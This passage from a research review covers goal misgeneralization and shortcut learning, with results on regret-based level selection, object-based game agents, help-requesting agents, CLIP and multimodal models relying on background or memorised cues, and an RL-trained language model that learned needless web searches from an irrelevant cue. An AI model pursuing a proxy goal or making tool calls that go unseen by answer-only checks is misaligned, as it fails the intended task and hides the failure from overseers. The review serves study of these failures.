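G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward and π′ ranges over all possible policies. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in 99% of the mazes and a regret of 1, the maximum, in the rest. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible. In practice, a program called the adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. The table shows how this changes the incentive.

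| Share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere | Average reward for going to the corner | Average reward for finding the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The adversary only has to find mazes where the agent earns less reward than it could, which doesn't require detecting that the agent is heading for the corner.

If walls surround the cheese in some mazes, every agent scores 0 there, and an adversary that chose the levels with the lowest reward would keep choosing those mazes, even though agents learn nothing from them. An adversary that maximizes regret would not favor them, because regret is zero when no policy could do better. Group DRO has a similar weakness to the low-reward adversary when one group is unavoidably hard.

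### Two theorems about rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly does worse than the best policy for the true goal. They use three numbers to describe the change from training to use:

- α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.
- β is the larger share of distinguishing levels in the new situation.
- C is a minimum loss. In each distinguishing level, at least one policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly earns more than C less than the best policy.

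The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and training finds some policy within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly in the new situation, and its average reward there may fall short of the best possible by more than β·C. In the maze example, α is 0.01, so the theorem applies if ε is at least 0.01. If 90% of the new mazes were distinguishing and C were 0.5, the agent's average reward could be more than 0.45 points per maze below the best possible.

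A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. This shows that ordinary training can end with the wrong goal, but whether it does also depends on which policies are easy for the network to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem is that a policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best average reward in the new situation, whatever the mix of levels. They assume that the agent can see the whole level, so some policy could act perfectly in every level and have no regret. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is also at most ε. If the agent sees only part of the level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

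The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It also requires the true reward to be correct in the rare levels, where developers are most likely to have overlooked a problem with it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They don't assume that developers know the proxy goal or can tell which levels are distinguishing.

### Results in three grid worlds

Real adversaries have to search for high-regret levels and estimate the regret. To see how well this works, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small games modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues:

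- **Cheese in the corner:** the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze.
- **Cheese on a dish:** the cheese is usually in the same place as a dish, which earns nothing.
- **Keys and chests:** ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. All the methods updated the agent with PPO but chose its training levels differently. Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws levels at random. Prioritized level replay (PLR) also draws random levels, but stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random changes to the stored levels, keeping new versions with high regret.

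The researchers tried two ways of measuring regret, an estimate and an exact calculation. The estimate subtracts the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever received there. The exact calculation instead uses the highest possible reward, which a separate program finds by solving the level. Such a program would rarely be practical in a more complex game.

| Training method | How regret was measured | Result on distinguishing levels |
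|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Not used | Needed about 10% distinguishing levels for the corner and the keys, and about 1% for the dish |
| PLR | Estimate | Worked at 1% for the corner, but generally the least robust of the regret methods |
| PLR | Exact | Worked at 1% for the corner |
| ACCEL | Estimate | Worked at 1% for the corner, but did worse than domain randomization for the keys |
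| ACCEL | Exact | Worked well in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001% |

The best combination therefore needed about a thousandth as many distinguishing levels as domain randomization in the dish game, and a ten-thousandth as many in the other two games. The adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than random drawing would have, except for the estimate-based methods in keys and chests. Unlike the ACE study, this one trained some agents only on distinguishing levels, which provided a ceiling for comparison. Those agents scored below the theoretical maximum, partly because some test levels had no solution.

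The failure in keys and chests came from the regret estimate. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest there. If it still opens one on average, its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more. In an ordinary level with 10 chests, the agent is more likely to have done well once by luck, so the estimate correctly shows room for improvement. The adversary therefore selects ordinary levels too often and the ones that would correct the agent too rarely. This problem affected ACCEL more than PLR, perhaps because ACCEL's edits produced more levels with misleading estimates.

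None of the methods could replay distinguishing levels that never appeared in training. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one by, for example, moving the cheese out of the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels at the start.

The results are strong evidence that choosing levels by regret can prevent goal misgeneralization in simple games where the agent receives a complete 15-by-15 map of the level. They also show that the method can do worse than random training when regret is estimated poorly. Good estimates are likely to be harder to get in larger games.

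### Agents that act through named objects

Both approaches so far change what the agent experiences. Delfosse and colleagues, who discovered the shortcut in Pong, instead limit what information the agent can use. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck agents (SCoBots) apply the idea of a concept bottleneck to games in three stages:

1. A detector lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position, size and color.
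2. Fixed formulas calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or how fast one is moving.
3. A small network learns to choose an action from these properties and relations. The researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow.

In Skiing, for example, a person can see that the agent turned right because it was more than 15 pixels from the left-hand flag. An action in a game usually depends on where objects are in relation to each other. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the stage that calculates these relations, the decision trees did worse in six of nine Atari games.

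A person can correct the agent by deleting an object, property or relation from its input before training. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent's paddle. The new agent played well whether or not the paddle was visible, because it had learned to return the ball with steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach. The deletion also removed some useful information, since a player who sees the opponent could aim away from it, but the agent still won.

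A person can also use the named objects to write an additional reward. In Kangaroo, where agents learn to punch monkeys, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for climbing and for moving in the right direction on each floor. The agent then completed the level and reached the baby kangaroo. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent based on its distance from the next two flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. A person's correction can therefore introduce a new proxy goal, although the named objects make it easier to see what to change.

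The table shows average scores after 20 million frames of training, with three training runs for each kind of agent. Higher scores are better in every game.

| Game | Ordinary PPO agent | Object-based agent | Object-based agent with human guidance | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
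| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Without guidance, the object-based agents did about as well as the ordinary agents or better in every game, so using named objects did not reduce performance much here. Guidance helped most in Skiing, where the other two agents did worse than random play. It lowered the score in Boxing, possibly because the researchers had also removed the boxers' earlier positions, which show how they are moving.

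The comparison has some limits. The guided agents sometimes received rewards written for a single game, and the ordinary agents did not. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version of the games that randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. On an older version, with somewhat different training, the ordinary agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix.

The main practical difficulty is the object detector. Delfosse and colleagues used one that reads the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, which isn't possible with a camera. To imitate a weaker detector, they hid 5% of the objects and shifted the others by a few pixels. Agents that kept the small network instead of a decision tree learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. A real detector's mistakes may be less random, such as always missing the same object. The list of objects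 also leaves out the layout of a maze, which an agent needs in Ms. Pac-Man.

The researchers supplied the guidance themselves, so the results don't show whether other people could find and correct a shortcut by reading the decision tree. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that researchers who study concept bottlenecks promise a lot about interpretability but rarely test those promises with people.

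Deleting an object might not help in CoinRun either, because an agent can follow the rule "always move right" without using any object. Adding a reward for approaching the coin would not help if the coin were always at the right-hand end, because moving right would earn that reward too.

### Asking an expert for help

An agent with the wrong goal could still behave well if it recognized unfamiliar situations and let an expert take over. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent was trained with the coin at the right-hand end of each level, and the expert was another agent trained with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

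The researchers first had the agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved its score, but it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Having it ask when a program detected an unusual observation worked better. Asking at random moments worked about as well as using this program and clearly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

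Trinh and colleagues showed that much better timing was possible by training two more programs to decide when to ask, this time on the test levels themselves. Both far outperformed the other methods. The program given the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked mostly near ledges, where coins often lay, whether or not a coin was visible.

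Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin. Their evidence is indirect, and Langosco and colleagues had found that a visible coin slightly influenced their own agents. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, CoinRun differs from Waterbirds, where networks that relied on the background still stored enough information to recognize the birds. In that case, retraining only the last layer would not be enough to make the agent look for coins.

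Later work suggests that the timing problem is general. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back. Across 19 game and robot environments, no method was consistently the best, and all were far from the best possible timing.

### What each method needs

The studies used different games and scores, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Each method's requirements are a better guide to where a developer could use it.

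| Method | What the developer needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Unlabeled new levels, one human answer and time for more training | Neither hypothesis matches the intended goal |
| Minimax regret training | The true reward in rare levels, and a way to find or create those levels | The regret estimate favors the wrong levels |
| Object-based agents | A reliable object detector and a person who notices the shortcut | The detector misses something, or the shortcut doesn't depend on a named object |
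| Asking for help | An expert who is available while the agent acts | The agent asks too late |

In a simulated game, the program usually has the coin's location and can give the correct reward in any level it creates. Minimax regret training suits this case, and a developer who already suspects the proxy goal can just move the coin in some training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that if only ordinary levels are available before the agent is used, developers may have to rely on something else, such as asking for help.

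ACE is designed for a new situation where no program can calculate the true reward. Kahn reports that Rebecca Gorman, Aligned AI's chief executive, saw possible uses in robotics. Getting one human answer would be easy there, but completing the 100,000 steps of practice might be hard. In a game, an agent can take those steps quickly and restart whenever it dies, while a physical robot would have to practice in real time and could break something.

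## Do large pretrained models still rely on shortcuts?

Most of the classifiers and agents described so far learned a single task from a fairly narrow set of examples. Large pretrained models first learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or texts, and people then apply them to many tasks. These data include exceptions to most correlations, such as polar bears on grass, and scale has reduced some of the errors. However, models from 2024 to 2026 still make many mistakes when a familiar cue is missing or misleading.

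### Shape against texture

The earlier example of a cat with an elephant's skin comes from a test of whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such pictures with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the textures of another. A standard network trained on ImageNet gave the cat a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. People mostly classify such pictures by shape.

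The same kind of network learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on images with altered textures, so its design hadn't prevented it from using shape. Training on ordinary photos did little to make it use shape, because texture predicted the class so well.

This test compares only shape and texture, so a network that relies more on shape could still depend on the background. Users also rarely need to classify images like a cat with elephant skin, so tests with natural photos are closer to how classifiers are used.

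### Image-text models and unusual backgrounds

CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with text, can classify photos without further training. It compares a photo with the phrase "A photo of" followed by each possible class name, and picks the closest match. Since it has never trained on the task, any shortcut it uses must come from pretraining.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's version of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and text, on Waterbirds. CLIP recognized 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% on land. It recognized 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% on water. The background still mattered, although CLIP's lowest accuracy was higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got with ordinary training.

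Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that older test sets can make CLIP look too good. Researchers had designed those sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, and CLIP's web data may even include some of the test photos. They therefore built a new set, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's own weaknesses:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations.
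2. They removed unclear or mislabeled photos by hand and labeled each background, such as snow, grass or sky.
3. They ran one CLIP model on the photos and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds.
4. For each animal, they put the photos with the best background in an "easy" group and those with the worst in a "hard" group.

The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model used for the selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

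Wang and colleagues then tested 21 CLIP models, and all did worse on the hard photos. The table shows some of these 2024 results, for networks ranging from ViT-B/16, the smallest, to ViT-bigG/14, the largest.

| Network | Pretraining data | Easy photos | Hard photos | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
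| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion pairs of the same kind hardly changed the drop in accuracy. Larger networks and more carefully filtered data, such as DataComp, reduced it, but part of that improvement came from better accuracy overall. With LAION-2B, the error rate rose from 26.8% on easy photos to 46.8% on hard ones for the smallest network in the table, and from 12.4% to 23.0% for the largest. The larger network made about half as many mistakes on both kinds of photo, but an unusual background still nearly doubled its error rate.

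The photos were selected using one model, which exaggerates the problem for that model. Its accuracy fell by 30.2 points, while three networks of the same size with other pretraining data lost 22 to 24. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds can't fully explain the gaps. For example, a vulture usually has its wings spread in the sky but not in a tree, so the bird itself looks different.

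Ordinary ImageNet networks lost less accuracy than CLIP between the easy and hard photos. This doesn't make them more robust in general, since the researchers had picked photos that mislead CLIP. By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) tested spurious features, including 50 from Spurious ImageNet, and found that CLIP was better than standard classifiers at telling the real object from the misleading cue. Larger versions of CLIP did better still. But CLIP did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with words in the picture. The printed word on a HappyFaces photo might therefore mislead it more than a background would.

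### Objects without their usual surroundings

Multimodal language models can answer written questions about pictures. *SpurLens* searches for the cues they depend on. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. For each suggestion, an object detector ranks photos by how clearly they show it. The model then answers three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for the 50 or 100 photos at each end of the ranking. *SpurLens* keeps the cue with the largest difference in answers between the two ends.

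It does this once for photos that contain the object, where the score is how often the model correctly answers "yes", and once for photos without it, where the score is how often the model wrongly answers "yes". The table shows averages for everyday objects in COCO, a large collection of labeled photos.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
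|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B (2024) | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, had smaller gaps here than the 2024 models, but it had a larger gap than the older Qwen2-VL on 100 ImageNet classes. Without the cue, its recognition fell from 97.0% to 83.3%, while Qwen2-VL's fell from 98.4% to 91.7%. It also reported an absent object in 18.8% of ImageNet photos that showed the cue, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL. Because Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, its results are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

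Picking the cue with the largest gap makes the averages higher than for a typical cue. The researchers compared the gaps they found with those from random rankings and concluded that chance does not explain them. They warn against using the scores to rank models, because each model has its own set of worst cues.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When told to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, LLaVA recognized more objects without their cue (91.2%, up from 85.2%) but also wrongly reported more absent objects when the cue was there (24.6%, up from 12.5%). Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first had the opposite effect, lowering both its false reports (from 9.5% to 4.0%) and its recognition without the cue (from 91.9% to 82.3%). Both prompts seem mostly to have changed how readily the model answers "yes".

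The problem may begin in the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers before the language part of the model uses them. Better instructions can't restore information that the encoder has left out. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the classifiers also recognized objects about six percentage points less often without the cue.

### Counting from memory

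A multimodal model can also use its general knowledge as a shortcut. When asked how many legs a chicken in a picture has, it can answer "two" without counting and nearly always be right. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by altering pictures of familiar things. They added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to dogs and other mammals, and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and changed one cell in patterned grids to break the pattern.

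Five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly. On altered versions, they averaged 17.05%, and about three-quarters of all their answers would have been right for the unaltered pictures. The average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50%. Without these, it would be about 11%. On questions about animal legs, they averaged 2.1%.

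Vo and colleagues then changed the pictures or the instructions to see what would help.

| Condition | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Altered pictures | 17.1% |
| With the subject's name written in the picture | 12.6% |
| Told to use only what is visible | 18.9% |
| Asked to double-check the answer | 19.8% |
| With the background removed or replaced | 38.1% |

Removing the background more than doubled accuracy. Stripes alone suggest Adidas less strongly than the same stripes on a shoe. Reminding the model to look carefully had little effect.

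GPT-4.1's accuracy at reporting how many legs an animal had rose from 9.5% to 60.8% after it received labeled examples, including one of a five-legged animal, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With the same help, o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, and it sometimes responded that the labels might be wrong. Even GPT-4.1's gain may not reflect counting, because every altered animal had one extra leg. A model could have used the hint to add one to the usual number without counting the legs in the image.

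Unlike the recognition errors in SpurLens, these mistakes don't seem to come from the vision encoder. A simple classifier trained on the output of such encoders got the number of legs right 95.3% of the time. The encoder's output contains the leg count, but the rest of the model doesn't use it, much as the networks trained on Waterbirds could recognize the birds but still relied on the background.

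Size did not help among the open models. Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar wrong answer 67.9% of the time with 72 billion weights and 52.6% of the time with 7 billion. Training on a different task helped more. Moondream-2B, a very small model that learned to point to each object, got 74.4% of the animal questions right but scored 0% on the patterned grids, so learning to point doesn't help with every kind of image.

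When Vo and colleagues later tested two newer models, Grok-4 scored 17.7% overall and GPT-5 scored 30.7%. GPT-5 correctly answered 84.7% of the questions about missing or replaced chess pieces but only 4.8% of those about animals. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so the test isn't trivial for people either. These scores are from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. *CounterCount* (May 2026) also tests whether models report the number of ears or wheels in a picture or the usual number. It marks the relevant region of each picture, which makes it easier to check whether a model used the right evidence.

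### Training on human similarity judgments

If models organize pictures differently from people, training them on human judgments might make them rely on the features that matter to people. These judgments can be collected with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. A vision model represents each picture as a point in a space where similar pictures lie close together, so its answer is the picture outside the closest pair. The model's agreement with people is the share of triples on which its answer matches the human choice.

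Asked to pick the odd one out from pictures of a lizard, a dog and a green leaf, a person would probably pick the leaf, because the other two are animals. A model that pairs the lizard with the leaf because both are green would pick the dog. According to *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, models often have trouble with things that are related in meaning but look different, and they generally miss the hierarchy that places "pet dog" within "animal".

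Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues address this with a method called AligNet in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in November 2025. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, they first trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments. They use the teacher to pass the structure of these judgments on to other vision models, so people don't have to judge every picture those models train on. Google DeepMind (2025), which took part in the project, reports that the training brought models closer to human knowledge and made them more robust and better at generalizing.

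However, agreement with people and resistance to shortcuts are separate properties. AligNet could plausibly improve both, since a model that learns to group a polar bear on grass with other bears has less need to rely on a snowy background. But a model can agree with people on most triples and still rely on the background when two animals look alike. A network that receives only gray images can't use the color shortcut in Colored MNIST, even if it groups pictures in ways no person would. Human-like knowledge can also create a shortcut, as when a model relies on the learned fact that chickens have two legs. General gains in robustness don't show that a model has stopped using shortcuts, because it may classify blurred or unusual photos more accurately while relying on the same cues. A direct test would compare accuracy on the same objects with and without their usual backgrounds, before and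 after the human-based training.

### A shortcut learned from rewards

A pretrained model can also acquire a new shortcut when developers train it further. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) showed this with a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 math questions, for which code is useful.

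The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training made the behavior in the more successful attempts more likely. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise, whichever tool the model used.

In each experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to every factual question and to none of the math questions, so the correlation between the cue and the kind of question was complete. They tried three cues that suggest looking something up:

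- a line that resembles a label from a web index;
- the tag "REFERENCE";
- an instruction to put the final answer between markers, a format common in systems that retrieve documents.

They then added the cue to math questions, where searching doesn't help. Some questions came from the same collection as the training questions (DeepMath), and others were school-level problems from a different collection (GSM8K). The table shows how often the model searched when the cue was present.

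| Cue | Test questions | Before training | Trained without the cue | Trained with the cue | Trained with the cue and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 0.2% | 2.1% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 0.1% | 1.5% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| Reference | DeepMath | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Reference | GSM8K | 0.2% | 1.5% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 0.2% | 3.9% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
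| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.4% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

The two control columns make this good evidence that reinforcement learning added the shortcut. The original model and a model given the same training without the cue almost never searched in response to it. With the cue removed from the test questions, the models trained with it searched at most 2.7% of the time.

A developer who checked only the final answers could easily miss this. Accuracy on GSM8K was nearly the same with the web-index cue (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), because the model could ignore the useless search results and still solve the problem. The answer-format cue lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

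The shortcut did not form for every cue. When the researchers added code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the math questions in training, the model did not start running much more code on factual questions. They suggest that the model learns to associate a cue with a tool only if it learns to use the tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed at 45% to 50% on math.

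The meaning of the cue also mattered. Yang and colleagues swapped the cues so that the code-related ones accompanied factual questions. The code-related cues then predicted the need for a search as reliably as the web-index label had, but they raised the search rate on math questions by at most 3.5 points. The model probably associated words like "web index" with searching before this training, which would make that link easier to strengthen.

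The researchers also varied the share of training questions with the answer-format cue that were factual. At 80%, the cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it made no difference. They ran each experiment with only one random seed and 30 training steps, so the exact threshold and the explanation based on skill are both uncertain. The explanation also rests on a comparison of just two tasks.

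The penalty in the table's last column subtracted 0.5 points of reward for each tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. This nearly eliminated the useless searches, and accuracy on the math questions stayed about the same or improved. But the judge's instructions defined a necessary call, and it could recognize that a math question doesn't need a web search. The penalty would help less where the judge can't identify which tool a task needs, or where it relies on the same cue as the model it is judging.
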